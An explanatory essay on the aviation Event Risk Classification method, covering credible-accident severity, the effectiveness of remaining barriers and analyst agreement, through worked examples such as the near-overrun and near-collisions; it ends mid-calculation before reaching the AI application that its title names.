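# Grading aviation safety events by the barriers that remained, and applying the method to blocked AI outputs

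## Why a past event needs its own kind of risk rating

Event Risk Classification (ERC) is a method for grading a single past aviation safety event. Airlines use it to decide which incoming reports need attention first. The grade depends on judgements of how bad an accident the event could have become and how effective the remaining barriers were. A barrier, which aviation texts also call a "risk control", is any device, procedure or human action that can stop an event from becoming an accident. The ARMS Working Group, a group of safety practitioners, developed ERC between 2007 and 2010, and a later European Union scheme is based on the same idea.

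An occurrence, or event, is anything that happened and affected safety or could have done so, such as a cigarette end in a lavatory, a wrong figure on an aircraft's load sheet, or a landing that used nearly all of the runway. An airline may have thousands of these on file, and nearly all of them ended without harm. Sorting them by the harm they did would therefore put almost all of them in the same category.

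### How a report reaches an analyst

The sorting takes place inside a safety management system (SMS), the standing arrangements an aviation organisation uses to look for hazards, judge their risk, act on it and check whether the action worked. The common framework comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) lists the framework's four components as safety policy, objectives and resources; safety risk management; safety assurance; and safety promotion. Much of the industry has to run an SMS, because states must require one of listed service providers, according to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a briefing for a regional safety meeting in Cairo. The amendment, which applies from 26 November 2026, adds to that list certified heliports, operators of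 remotely piloted aircraft authorised to fly internationally, and the maintenance organisations that serve those operators.

Risk rating belongs to the second component and draws mostly on reports. Pilots file air safety reports, cabin crew file cabin safety reports, and mechanics file maintenance reports. Some reports are mandatory and some are confidential. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide to the method by the agency's Safety Management Panel, adds two other sources, the monitoring of recorded flight data and audits of normal flights. Both can reveal events that no crew member wrote down. All of this information goes to the people responsible for operational safety, typically the safety department, and flight operations managers, technical staff or other specialists help when an event calls for them.

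### Barriers, and the accident behind the event

*How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology* (Nisula, 2010) explains the group's thinking with the example of a cigarette in an aircraft lavatory. (Jari Nisula, who managed airline safety management systems at Airbus, presented the work on the group's behalf.) A passenger smokes, the crew find the butt, there is no fire, and somebody writes a report. The analyst has to picture what else could have happened. A small fire might have injured a few passengers and forced a landing and an evacuation. Toxic fumes might have killed some of the people on board. In the worst case, the fire might have grown until the crew lost control of the aircraft.

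Several barriers separated the lit cigarette from any of those accidents. The first, the ban on smoking, had already failed. The others were the smoke detector, the fire-resistant container, the extinguisher, and cabin materials chosen because they do not give off poisonous fumes when they burn. On this view, an accident is an event that got past every barrier in its path, and an incident is one that some barrier stopped.

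Some barriers keep an aircraft out of a dangerous state. A windshear detector, for example, helps a crew stay clear of sudden changes in the wind. Other barriers help people get out of a dangerous state they are already in, as TCAS does when it warns two crews that their aircraft may collide. ARMS calls the point between these two kinds of barrier an undesirable operational state. After that point, only a successful recovery or luck prevents an accident.

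Nisula warns against ending the scenario before it reaches an accident. "Release of an unairworthy aircraft" is the wrong outcome to assess for a maintenance error, because an unairworthy aircraft standing at a gate has harmed no one. If a mechanic leaves tools in an electronics bay, the reference has to be something like a computer failure in flight, an overloaded crew, and a crash on approach. For the cigarette, the reference is a fatal fire, however improbable. The low probability enters the rating through the barriers.

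The picture is a simplification. ICAO lists among the method's limitations that it is built on a linear model of accident causation, which is at odds with systems thinking. Some accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, and in those cases an analyst may find no obvious barrier to count. Nisula had conceded part of this in 2009, noting that barriers interact, that the failure of some brings down the whole system while the failure of others only reduces the safety margin, and that people can bypass or switch off many of them. The simplification seems acceptable for a first sorting of reports, but it would be a weak basis for explaining why an accident happened.

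### The four risks an analyst might mean

An airline learns something about danger from a landing that nearly went wrong, and it would like to put a number on what it learned. But rating the risk of a past event is odd, because risk requires uncertainty. If an aircraft landed yesterday and everyone walked off, nothing about that landing can go wrong any more. Nisula (2009), in *Operational Risk Assessment*, remarked that the very idea of risk-assessing historical events "should make alarm bells sound".

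The group's way out was to ask which risk the analyst has in mind. Nisula offered four candidates:

1. The risk that the event was an accident. This is zero, because there was no accident.
2. The risk, at the time, that the event would escalate into an accident, given what had already happened.
3. The risk that exactly the same event will happen again and end in an accident. Nisula puts this at zero too, since no event repeats itself in every detail.
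4. The risk that a similar event will happen in future and end in an accident.

Airlines had been trying to rate similar future events, mostly without saying so. They used the ordinary risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood on which the analyst picks a square. The matrix is reasonable for a planned change or a continuing problem with clear limits, but it leaves too much undefined for a single event, as Nisula's main example shows.

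A single-aisle aircraft with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of the runway on landing, after a maintenance error reduced its braking. The only damage is a few blown tyres. The analyst now has to enter a severity, and could rate the actual damage, the most likely accident or the worst case. The most likely accident would have been an overrun with some injuries and few deaths, if any. The worst case is an overrun that kills everyone on board. Should the analyst also allow for a larger or fuller aircraft, or an airport with more dangerous ground beyond the runway?

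Likelihood is also ambiguous, since it could mean the chance of the same maintenance error, of another near-overrun from any cause, or of an actual overrun. Three readings of severity and three of likelihood give nine possible ratings of one landing, even before anyone decides which aircraft types and airports to include. Official guidance did not resolve the ambiguity. ICAO's definition of risk at the time referred to the "worst foreseeable situation", and Nisula objected that this tends to imply the death of everyone on board even when a slow overrun is far more probable.

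Nisula found the same problem in ICAO's training material. One exercise described a fuel spill, about 25 metres long and 5 metres wide, from an Airbus A310 ready to leave its stand. The model answer rated a resulting fire as "remote" in probability and "hazardous" in severity, which gave the code 3B. Nisula asked whether that rating applied only to this airport, only to A310s, or to every kind of fuel spill. The exercise did not include an answer. Frequency, Nisula wrote, "is not a property of one single historical event". Varying only the aircraft type, the airport, the hour and whether the aircraft was refuelling or pushing back produces dozens of "similar" events, each with its own likelihood.

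Two competent people can therefore apply the same matrix correctly to the same report and choose different squares. In its FAQ, ARMS gave this as a reason for needing a new method, explaining that results were inconsistent because analysts answered "severity of what?" and "likelihood of what?" differently. A second complaint was that multiplying severity by likelihood does not properly account for existing barriers.

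### Why adding the ratings counts frequency twice

Even if an airline settled all these definitions, adding up its ratings would still give misleading results. A safety manager would want such totals to judge whether one airport carries more risk than another, or whether this year is worse than last.

In an invented example, airport A has two near-overruns a year and airport B has six. Every event has a severity score of 10, and the likelihood score equals the airport's yearly count. Each event at A then scores 10 × 2 = 20, for a total of 40, and each event at B scores 10 × 6 = 60, for a total of 360. B is rated nine times as risky as A, although it has only three times as many events. The analyst counted the frequency when rating each event, and the manager counted it again when adding up the ratings. In general, *n* events of severity *S* total *S* × *n*², but the total should be proportional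 to *S* × *n*.

Real matrices use a few coarse classes of likelihood, so the distortion is usually smaller than this and less regular. It disappears when both airports fall in the same class. But when the classes differ, the more frequent kind of event always looks worse than it is.

Likelihood ratings also go out of date. An airline might rate the likelihood of the year's first near-overrun as "low", but by the sixth, "medium" would be more accurate for all of them. Nisula pointed out that the airline would have to re-rate old events every time a new one arrived, and that no safety office can do this in practice.

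### Event-based risk

The ARMS group chose to rate the risk of escalation at the time, the second candidate in Nisula's list, and left recurrence out of the rating. It called this event-based risk, meaning the risk that one particular event carried while it was happening. Nisula also describes it as the risk to the people on the aircraft that day. Risk requires uncertainty, which the analyst restores by considering the event from a moment when the outcome was still open.

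Most of the "of what?" questions then have a definite answer. The analyst keeps the actual aircraft, passengers, airport and weather, and changes only one thing, by imagining that the event went on to become an accident. Other events do not affect the rating, so a new report does not make an old rating out of date. Ratings can also be validly added together, because the number of events is counted only once, in the sum.

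ERC gets at event-based risk with two questions:

- Suppose the event had gone on to become an accident. What is the most credible accident it would have been?
- How effective were the barriers that still stood between the event and that accident?

Nisula phrases the two questions informally as "how bad would it have been?" and "how close did it get?" To answer the second, the analyst considers only the barrier that stopped the event and any working barriers behind it, not those that had already failed.

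The aircraft with 110 passengers could credibly have overrun the runway at low speed, causing injuries but not multiple deaths. Nisula finds no remaining barrier, such as a net across the end of the runway. The aircraft stopped on the runway instead of just beyond it through luck or favourable conditions. The event therefore falls in the red part of the ERC matrix, with a value of 500 on a scale from 1 to 2500, even though the outcome was a few blown tyres.

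Nisula argues that the rating measures probability as well as severity, even though the event is over and no longer has a frequency. The probability is reflected in the remaining safety margin, since escalation was less likely if the remaining barriers were strong. That seems right, but analysts still have to make a hard judgement about an accident that did not happen. Nisula accepts that some subjectivity remains in deciding whether the event could have escalated at all and how strong the barriers were. ICAO considers the rating far less subjective than one from a typical risk matrix, provided that competent people make it with the right operational staff. The panel bases this claim on the design of the method and cites no trial in which several analysts rated the same events.

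The rating has to be quick. Under the ARMS manual of March 2010, analysts rate a report preferably within one or two days, usually before any investigation and with little information beyond the report itself. Nisula calls the result a first-cut classification. Analysts use it to identify events that need immediate attention, and every event then goes into the database with its rating.

A separate method, Safety Issue Risk Assessment (SIRA), is used to assess future risk. It applies to a continuing problem with stated limits, such as windshear on the approach to one named airport. Unlike ERC, it takes frequency into account, measured as how often the trigger for the accident sequence occurs. In an event rated with ERC, some barriers have usually failed already, whereas a SIRA analyst assumes that all the barriers are working and that each has some chance of failing.

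### The group behind the method

The ARMS Working Group began work in June 2007. ARMS first stood for Airline Risk Management Solutions and later for Aviation Risk Management Solutions. The group deliberately drew its members from airlines, maintenance organisations, air traffic control and other parts of the industry, because it believed that people who had to use the method would keep it practical. By mid-2009 they had put in more than 150 working days. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, they worked under the auspices of ECAST, the European Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The full account of both methods, *The ARMS Methodology for Operational Risk Assessment in Aviation Organisations*, followed in March 2010.

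The ARMS group says it has finished its work and plans no further development. ICAO noted in 2024 that nobody had reviewed the process since 2010 and that the method has no current custodian. The method is still in use and widely taught by training companies, and ICAO (2025) includes it in the material for a course on safety risk management. Airlines may adapt the matrix to their own operations, but nobody is responsible for issuing a corrected edition.

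## First question: which accident could this event have become?

Question 1 of ERC is about the most credible accident. The analyst answers with one of four severity classes, which determines the row of the matrix. The ARMS manual gives a threshold and some typical cases for each class.

| Row | Threshold | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | Loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths | Loss of control, mid-air collision, uncontrollable fire on board, collision with terrain |
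| Major accident | One or two deaths, multiple serious injuries, or major damage to the aircraft | High-speed collision on a taxiway, major turbulence injuries |
| Minor injuries or damage | Minor injuries or minor damage to the aircraft | Pushback accident, minor weather damage |
| No accident outcome | No possible injury or damage | Diversion, delay, one person falling ill |

The rows describe the imagined accident, so the actual damage does not determine which row applies. A diversion that was expensive for the airline may still belong in the bottom row, and a flight that landed on time and undamaged may belong in the top one.

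These classes are coarse. A crash that kills three people falls in the same row as one that kills three hundred. The second and third rows also leave a gap between them. If one passenger breaks a leg and nobody else is hurt, the injury is worse than "minor" but does not count as "multiple serious injuries". The analyst has to choose one of the two rows, and when no effective barrier remained, that choice sets the index at either 100 or 500.

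To identify the accident, the manual suggests considering what the people involved might have done, how the hazard might have interfered with the flight, and how the barriers might have behaved. For example, a report might describe a wrong figure on a load sheet. The crew might have used it to calculate their take-off speeds, the aircraft might have been heavier than they believed, and the cross-check that would have exposed the error might have failed. The analyst can then trace a path from the reported error to a catastrophic accident in which the aircraft cannot climb away from the end of the runway.

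### Most credible, most probable, worst

It is easy to answer a slightly different question by mistake, and the near-overrun with 110 passengers on board shows how much this matters. In an example with invented figures, the same landing, with the same weak brakes and the same runway, unfolds 1,000 times from touchdown. In 900 cases the aircraft stops on the runway, in 95 it rolls off the end slowly and some people are hurt, and in 5 it hits something and everyone on board dies.

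The most probable result is that nothing much happens. The worst result is the death of everyone on board. ERC asks for neither. It sets aside the 900 harmless landings and asks what the other 100 mostly look like, which is a slow overrun with injuries. In the notation of probability, the analyst looks for the accident *a* with the largest value of

P(*a* | this event, and it escalated)

and ignores how small the chance of escalation was. No analyst has such figures, of course. The formula only states what the judgement is about.

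Three analysts could agree on every fact in the report and still give this event different indexes. Nisula's answer, the slow overrun, led to an index of 500. An analyst who answered with the worst case would have reached 2500 if the column stayed the same, though a harsher row sometimes comes with a better column, which offsets part of the difference. An analyst who answered with the most probable result would have chosen the bottom row, where the index is 1.

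ICAO calls the credible outcome "subtly different" from the worst outcome, which analysts typically assess on the classical five-by-five matrix. In this example, the difference is a factor of five. ICAO also advises people to learn the classical matrix before ERC, so many presumably start ERC with the habit of looking for the worst case. The European scheme uses another term, the "worst likely" accident.

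### Why improbable accidents stay in

The ARMS manual tells analysts not to filter out improbable scenarios at this step, because question 2 will take the low probability into account. In the example of the cigarette in the lavatory, the extinguisher and the other barriers made a fatal fire very unlikely. An analyst who keeps the fatal fire as the scenario and then judges those barriers effective gets an index of 50. An analyst who dismisses the fatal fire as far-fetched, chooses the minor row, and then judges the barriers effective gets an index of 2. That index is too low because the analyst has counted the same barriers twice, once in choosing a lower row and once in choosing a better column.

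Nisula uses the fatal fire as the reference, although a small fire with a few injuries must be more common and so looks like the more credible accident by the test of the thousand landings. The choice is consistent with that test if "escalated" means that the remaining barriers failed. Small fires mostly stay small because a detector goes off and somebody uses an extinguisher. Without those barriers, a cabin fire tends to grow. This makes no difference for the near-overrun, because no barriers remained for the analyst to remove.

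The analyst can consider improbable accidents, but there must be a limit, or every event could be imagined ending in a crash. The idea of event-based risk suggests a rough limit, in which the analyst may change only how the barriers performed. A scenario that also requires a thunderstorm, when the day was clear, describes a different event.

### A kite and a missing door

In one of the manual's cases, an aircraft meets a kite on approach. ARMS works through two scenarios, scores them 20 and 50, and takes the higher figure.

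Each of those numbers appears in only one cell of the matrix, so the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. An index of 20 means a minor accident with minimal barriers. That fits a kite hitting the aircraft and doing light damage, since little would prevent the collision unless the pilot happened to see the kite. An index of 50 means a catastrophic accident with effective barriers. That fits a strike that leads to the loss of the aircraft, since a strong airframe, a second engine and a trained crew make that outcome very unlikely.

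The light damage is surely the more likely of the two accidents, but the rating comes from the other one. In practice, then, an analyst who finds several accidents credible rates each and keeps the highest index, which differs slightly from "choose the most credible accident". This seems sensible for a safety department deciding what to look at first, because the more likely accident does not always carry more risk.

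Keeping only the higher score is also a shortcut. The classic engineering definition of risk, which ICAO includes in its glossary for the method, is the probability of an accident multiplied by its losses. With two possible accidents, one would add the two products, which would give the kite event 70 instead of the 50 it gets under ARMS. The error is small, since the larger of two numbers is always at least half their sum. More worryingly, a longer list of scenarios can raise a rating but never lower it, so an analyst with more imagination or time will tend to produce higher ratings than a colleague who stops at the first plausible accident.

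The missing cockpit door is a harder test of the rule about improbable scenarios. The door is there to keep attackers away from the pilots, so the accident to consider is an attack on the flight deck and the loss of the aircraft, which belongs in the catastrophic row. The remaining barriers were passenger screening, the cabin crew and the other passengers. If the analyst judges them effective, the index is 50. An analyst could wrongly dismiss the attack as too unlikely, because the aircraft flies perfectly well without the door and on nearly every flight nobody tries to get in. That analyst would choose "no accident outcome", which gives an index of 1.

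Question 2 accounts less well for the low probability in this case. The extinguisher and the smoke detector make a fatal cabin fire improbable, and both count as barriers under question 2. An attack on the cockpit is improbable partly because of screening, but mostly because very few passengers want to attack a cockpit. The absence of an attacker is not a barrier, and neither question accounts for it. An analyst can compensate by rating the barriers generously, or can accept a rating that is somewhat too high. For a first sorting of reports, the second choice looks safer because it only means looking more closely at a door.

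### The bottom row

The hydraulic failure in the manual is a borderline case between a very improbable accident and no accident at all. An airliner normally has more than one hydraulic system. If one fails, the crew follow the checklist and land the aircraft. One analyst reasons that the aircraft can fly safely on the remaining systems, so the failure was an inconvenience and the event belongs in the bottom row, with an index of 1. Another reasons that the remaining systems are the barriers, and that question 1 requires imagining that they fail too. Because an aircraft with no hydraulic pressure may be uncontrollable, this analyst chooses the catastrophic row, judges the barriers effective, and assigns an index of 50.

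The second analyst follows the logic of the method more closely. But applying that logic strictly would remove most technical faults from the bottom row, since almost any system on an aircraft matters if every barrier behind it also fails. A safety office would then have hundreds of routine defects marked as possible catastrophes. The first analyst uses the bottom row the way a working airline needs to use it. It's hard to call either of them wrong, even though their answers differ by a factor of fifty.

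On the top three rows, the analyst goes on to choose among four columns. On the bottom row, ICAO explains, the four boxes merge into one and every event scores the same. Once the analyst has decided that no accident was possible, the index is 1 whatever the answer to question 2, even if four barriers failed one after another.

ARMS raises this danger for maintenance organisations, where a bottom-row rating can hide a systemic failure. In an invented example, an inspector finds that a mechanic signed for a task and never did it. The aircraft is still in the hangar, and the mechanic finishes the job that afternoon. If the mechanic signed because everybody on that shift signs first and works later, the hangar has a problem that no single report will show. Someone rating the event could still easily conclude that it could not have led to an accident, because the aircraft was never going to fly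 in that state, and give it an index of 1. Ten such reports add up to a fifth of the index for one cigarette end rated as a possible fatal fire.

Nisula's advice on maintenance errors suggests a better answer, which is that the reference should be whatever accident the unfinished task could cause in flight. The inspection then counts as the barrier that stopped the event. The event probably belongs in the catastrophic row, and question 2 applies again, so the analyst has to ask how good the inspection was and what other barriers remained after it.

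Maintenance staff may find that story hard to tell, since they rarely see what happens in the air. ICAO allows maintenance and air traffic control organisations to use ERC if they first develop a barrier model suited to their own work. If a maintenance model left out what happens in flight, staff would choose the bottom row far too often.

ERC deliberately leaves out recurrence, so even with a well-chosen row, a low index can be correct for one event but a poor guide to the system that produced it. A habit of early signatures should be assessed with SIRA, the companion method for continuing problems, but an analyst who reads only the high ratings won't notice the habit in the first place.

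### Do analysts choose the same row?

Question 1 is much better defined than "severity" on the ordinary matrix, but the hydraulic failure suggests that the question will still sometimes produce different answers.

The most relevant evidence comes from a large European airline, where Karanikas and Kaspers (2016, *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*) asked 10 accident investigators to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of 12 real events. Agreement among the investigators was low to moderate. In a second study at the same airline, Karanikas and Kaspers used software to weight the judgement of 14 experienced pilots and found that only 4 could reliably serve as experts.

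Karanikas and Kaspers present their work as a study of risk matrices in general, so it did not test ERC. It still raises doubts about ERC, because answering question 1 means identifying the most credible outcome, and accident investigators ought to be good at imagining accidents. The sample was small, with ten people and twelve events, and the one airline may not be typical. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* the researchers call the results "quite alarming" but say they do not mean to question the skills of experienced staff. They want organisations to understand that experience is different from expertise, and to train people in published methods of expert judgement.

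Nobody appears to have published a later study of how closely raters agree when they use ERC or the European scheme. That is surprising for a method from 2010 that ICAO describes as internationally recognised. Two pieces of related research give some idea of what such a study might find.

*A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a European Civil Aviation Conference workshop in Bratislava in April 2023, where investigators from several countries tried a related task. The 75 participants, in 9 groups, discussed real cases and classified each one, for example as an "incident" or a "serious incident". The organisers then compared their answers with the official classification and with the output of a machine-learning tool. In one case, the participants and the investigation agency differed because people interpreted the existing safety standards differently.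 In another, the agency first classified the event as an incident, then upgraded it to a serious incident because it wanted a public investigation to draw attention to the safety issue, though the event had not become any more dangerous. A rating that decides what happens next will always attract some pressure to choose the rating that brings the desired response, and ERC ratings help to decide which events an airline investigates.

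The other study, *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), shows why a simple percentage of agreement would not be enough. For this test of a small language model, three reviewers marked up aviation safety narratives, and the researchers measured agreement on 232 of them before the reviewers settled their differences. They used kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a narrative contained a hazard, kappa was 0.494, which is usually considered moderate. On whether it contained an event, all three reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.052, because one answer was so common that they would have agreed nearly as often by chance.

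ERC ratings could easily have the same property. If two analysts each put 95 of every 100 reports in the bottom row at random, they will agree on about 90 of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). That figure could reassure a safety manager, even though the two analysts would hardly ever pick out the same serious event.

ICAO responds to the charge of subjectivity mostly by discussing likelihood and barriers, which belong to the other question. It concludes that the gain in consistency is worth the trouble of running a separate process for future risks. It says only that the severity assessment is "fairly similar" to the one on a classical matrix. If so, disagreements over severity on the classical matrix probably carry over to question 1. Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a presentation for ICAO's Middle East office, suggests that a good understanding of the barriers in typical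 scenarios makes judgements about them less subjective. Chakib goes further about the European scheme, calling it "less bias-prone", but gives no data on agreement.

The suggestion about typical scenarios seems right for question 1 too. Two analysts who share a written list, with one line for a hydraulic failure and another for a missing door, have less to disagree about than two who work without one. An airline could also measure how much its own analysts disagree by having two of them grade a hundred old reports, which would take a few days. Each analyst would write down the imagined accident as well as the row, to show whether they had pictured different accidents or graded the same accident differently.

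## Second question: how effective were the barriers that remained?

After choosing a row, the analyst answers question 2 to choose the column, judging how well the remaining barriers protected the flight from the accident named in question 1. The four possible answers are effective, limited, minimal and not effective. ICAO explains that this judgement replaces the likelihood axis of the classical matrix.

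The guidance from Nisula comes down to four steps:

1. Ignore every barrier that had already failed.
2. Count the barrier that worked, which is the stopping barrier.
3. Add any barriers still in place behind it.
4. Judge the whole set together, by how many barriers it contains and how strong they are.

In ERC, the "remaining" barriers include the one that ended the event. They are all the barriers that could still have prevented the accident just before that one acted.

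In the example of the cigarette in the lavatory, the smoking ban had failed, so it is not counted. If the butt went into the waste bin, the fire-resistant container was probably the stopping barrier, and the smoke detector and the extinguisher were further barriers if it failed. The analyst has to check each barrier against the accident chosen in question 1. If that accident was a fire that left the aircraft uncontrollable, the non-toxic cabin materials hardly count, because they would protect passengers from fumes but do little to stop the fire.

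The analyst keeps the circumstances of the day fixed here too, but Nisula allows very rare exceptions. For example, if somebody typed a wrong figure on a load sheet, the analyst may consider a larger error than the real one, because the figure could as easily have been further out. A larger error would leave a smaller safety margin, so this exception can change which column the analyst chooses.

### The four columns

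| Column | Meaning | ARMS example | Index if the accident is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | A good safety margin, typically from several good barriers | A passenger smokes in the lavatory, and the accident would be a fire in flight | 50 |
| Limited | An abnormal situation that is harder to manage, with a considerable margin left | A moderate load-sheet error, which could cause slight trouble raising the nose at take-off | 102 |
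| Minimal | Some barriers in place, but with little total effect | A ground-proximity warning just before the aircraft would have hit the ground | 502 |
| Not effective | Only pure luck prevented the accident, or exceptional skill that nobody trains or requires | The near-overrun with reduced braking | 2500 |

The last column of the table gives the index for the top row only. The near-overrun, for instance, belongs one row down and scores 500. Chakib notes that an event that ended in an accident also counts as "not effective", since no barrier was left.

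These definitions seem to adapt easily. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, rewrote the severity rows to suit its records. It divided fatal accidents into three classes, with boundaries at 7 deaths and more than 38. But ATSB's *Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2021) keeps the same four columns and defines "effective" as several good barriers remaining.

A barrier's effectiveness depends on more than the quality of the device. The ground-proximity warning system alerts a crew that they are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. The device may be excellent, but in this example it sounds at the last moment, when the crew have seconds to react and no other protection if they react slowly. An earlier warning from the same device would leave a larger margin.

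Nisula concedes that barrier systems easily become too complex for any simple rule about their effectiveness. An airline can make this easier by preparing a barrier model, which lists the barriers that normally protect against each kind of accident. ICAO counts the need for this model as a limitation of the method, because somebody has to build it before the rating can begin.

Nisula's treatment of the fuel spill under the Airbus A310 gives an idea of how much judgement is involved. Nisula takes a fire under the aircraft as the most credible accident and places it in the major row. Four things made that accident less likely or less harmful:

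- Ignition sources near a parked aircraft are few, and some are forbidden.
- If a fire had started later, the aircraft would already have left the spill.
- The cabin would have kept an external fire out for some time.
- Passengers could have used some of the exits.

Nisula judges the remaining barriers "limited", which gives an index of 21. There were four barriers, but the set was not rated in the best column, presumably because some of them are weak. A cabin wall only delays a fire, and a fire underneath could block several exits.

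The aircraft's imminent departure isn't strictly a barrier, because nobody scheduled the pushback to prevent a fire. Nisula seems to use question 2 more loosely here, to judge the whole safety margin. An analyst who applied the definition of a barrier strictly would leave the departure out. That might well not change the column, but in a closer case the choice of reading could.

### Two near-collisions

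The ARMS manual rates two encounters between aircraft in flight. The credible accident in both is a mid-air collision, which belongs in the catastrophic row, so any difference between their index values must come from the column.

One example is an alert from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, in crowded uncontrolled airspace, where no air traffic controller is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Pilots there avoid each other mainly by planning their routes, listening to the radio and looking out of the window. By the time TCAS sounds an alert, those precautions have already let two aircraft come too close, so the analyst ignores them. The analyst counts TCAS because it worked. The only other barrier left is the chance that the pilots, whose lookout has already failed once, see each other at the last second. ARMS rates the remaining barriers as minimally effective, which gives an index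 of 502.

The crowded sky probably explains why TCAS was rated less effective than "limited". A pilot who climbs away from one aircraft may meet another, and TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, the radio device that replies to TCAS signals. An analyst who considered only TCAS itself and pilots' training in responding to its alerts might choose "limited" and an index of 102.

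The other encounter involves a microlight, a very small, light aircraft, near the path that airliners follow to land. ARMS rates the barriers as not effective, and the index is 2500. A pilot saw the other aircraft, but the rating gives almost no credit for this, even though looking out for traffic is a recognised way of avoiding collisions.

The barrier that remained was a pilot seeing the microlight early enough to turn away, and it was very unreliable. A microlight is hard to see from an airliner, the two aircraft close on each other quickly, and a crew preparing to land is busy inside the cockpit. Many microlights carry no transponder, and if this one had none, TCAS could not have given a warning. If the pilot had been looking at an instrument for those few seconds, nothing else would have kept the aircraft apart.

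British assessors also give the method little weight. The UK Airprox Board examines near-collisions in British airspace, and its *Airprox Barrier Assessment* divides protection against collision among nine barriers. "See-and-avoid", as pilots call this method, makes up 5% of the total in controlled airspace and 20% in uncontrolled airspace. These figures reflect the opinions of the people the board consulted and have no mathematical basis. They also measure a barrier's importance relative to the others, not how often it works. Still, if the only barrier left makes up 5% or 20% of the total, very little protection remains.

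ARMS chose the last column, in effect treating this sighting as luck. That rating is stricter than the wording of the columns requires. Pilots are supposed to look out for other aircraft, and flying schools teach them how, so a sighting is hardly "exceptional skill, which is not trained nor required". An analyst could reasonably call see-and-avoid a real but very weak barrier and choose "minimal", which would give an index of 502.

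### Why luck earns nothing

The question works only if luck does not count as a barrier. If it did, every event that ended harmlessly would have had at least one barrier that held, and the last column would contain only actual accidents. An airline also cannot control luck, whereas it can maintain a smoke detector or train a crew to respond to TCAS. Heroic flying is excluded for the same reason. A pilot who saves an aircraft with a manoeuvre that no training covers deserves credit, but the airline had no grounds for expecting it.

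The rule has a drawback, because some kinds of luck are much more dependable than others. Two aircraft that cross paths with no barrier between them will usually miss because the sky is so large. An aircraft with weak brakes nearing the end of a runway has much poorer odds, yet both events go in the last column. If the microlight passed several hundred metres away, an index of 2500 probably overstates the risk of a collision, and neither question gives the analyst a natural place to correct for that.

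ARMS doesn't always exclude luck. Nisula's worked example of SIRA, the companion method for continuing problems, is a maintenance error that cross-connects the flight controls, so that they respond in the wrong direction. If no check catches the error and the aircraft takes off, one of the two things that might save the flight is that the fault affects only one pilot's controls and, "by luck", the other pilot is flying. SIRA counts this as part of the recovery barrier, although Nisula considers recovery very difficult in any case.

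That makes sense for SIRA, because an estimate of future accidents should include everything that affects how often they happen. But event-based risk is also a probability, and luck affects it too. The exclusion of luck from ERC is therefore better understood as a practical rule to make sure somebody looks at these events than as a consequence of the definition of event-based risk. The European scheme instead gives "providence" a small weight.

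### "What stopped it?" and "what was left?"

ARMS warns analysts not to ask what stopped the event when the question is which barriers remained. The two questions are easy to confuse, especially because the barrier that stopped the event belongs in both answers.

In the near-collision in crowded airspace, the crews had only TCAS and a last look out of the window between them and a collision, so an analyst who asks what was left will enter an index of 502. An analyst who asks what stopped the collision will answer "TCAS" and may tick "effective" because it worked, giving an index of 50 and making the event look ten times less risky.

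It can also push a rating the other way. Suppose that a cabin crew member smells smoke and finds the cigarette before it has set fire to anything. Only one person's sense of smell stopped the event, so an analyst who looks no further might choose "minimal", with an index of 502. But the container, the detector and the extinguisher were all still available, so the better answer is "effective", with an index of 50.

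A small calculation with invented figures makes the difference clearer. Suppose that TCAS fails to resolve 1 in 10 of the encounters in which it's needed, and that a last-second sighting fails to prevent half of the collisions that are left. If the two barriers fail independently, the chance that the encounter would have become a collision is

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 1 in 20.

More generally, if the remaining barriers have chances of failure *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₖ, the risk of escalation is their product. A barrier that has already failed contributes a factor of 1, so the analyst can ignore it. One mistake is to reason that TCAS worked and so could not have failed, which sets its factor, and therefore the risk, to 0. Another is to treat TCAS as used up and leave it out, which gives a risk of 1 in 2. ERC uses words instead of figures, but analysts can make the same two mistakes with it.

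### Does the stopping barrier get credit for hindsight?

This calculation also answers an objection to counting the stopping barrier at all. The analyst knows that the barrier worked only because the event is over, so giving credit for it seems to lower the rating because the event ended well, a practice that ERC was meant to end.

The analyst credits the barrier that stopped the event for its general reliability, not for working that day. Before the alert, TCAS had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and the analyst uses that figure even though the crews avoided each other. Leaving out the barrier that stopped the event would be worse, because many incidents are stopped by a barrier with little behind it. These would all move towards the last column, whether a well-tested device stopped them or someone happened to look at the right moment.

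Nuclear safety uses a similar measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews reactor events that would have led to severe core damage if additional failures had occurred. According to NRC (1999), analysts map the observed failures onto the accident sequences in a risk model and calculate a conditional core damage probability, which a later NRC presentation defines as P(core damage | event). The calculation treats equipment that failed as failed and gives equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing. ERC is a much rougher version of the same idea that uses four verbal ratings instead of a risk model.

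The reply doesn't completely remove hindsight, because the analyst also knows which barriers failed. Two encounters could be identical until the moment TCAS should sound. If it works in one, the index is 502. If it stays silent in the other and the aircraft miss by luck, the index is 2500, even though both flights carried the same risk a minute earlier.

Nisula's definition of event-based risk does allow for this, since it takes as given whatever had already happened, and by the end more had gone wrong in the second encounter. A silent TCAS is also something the airline would want to know about. But there is a side effect when somebody adds up the ratings. Suppose there are 100 such encounters. TCAS fails in 10 of them, and luck saves half of those, which leaves 5 collisions. Now rate each encounter by the rules for question 2:

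- The 90 encounters that TCAS resolved each carried a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, for a total of 4.5.
- The 10 encounters in which TCAS failed each carried a risk of 0.5, for a total of 5.

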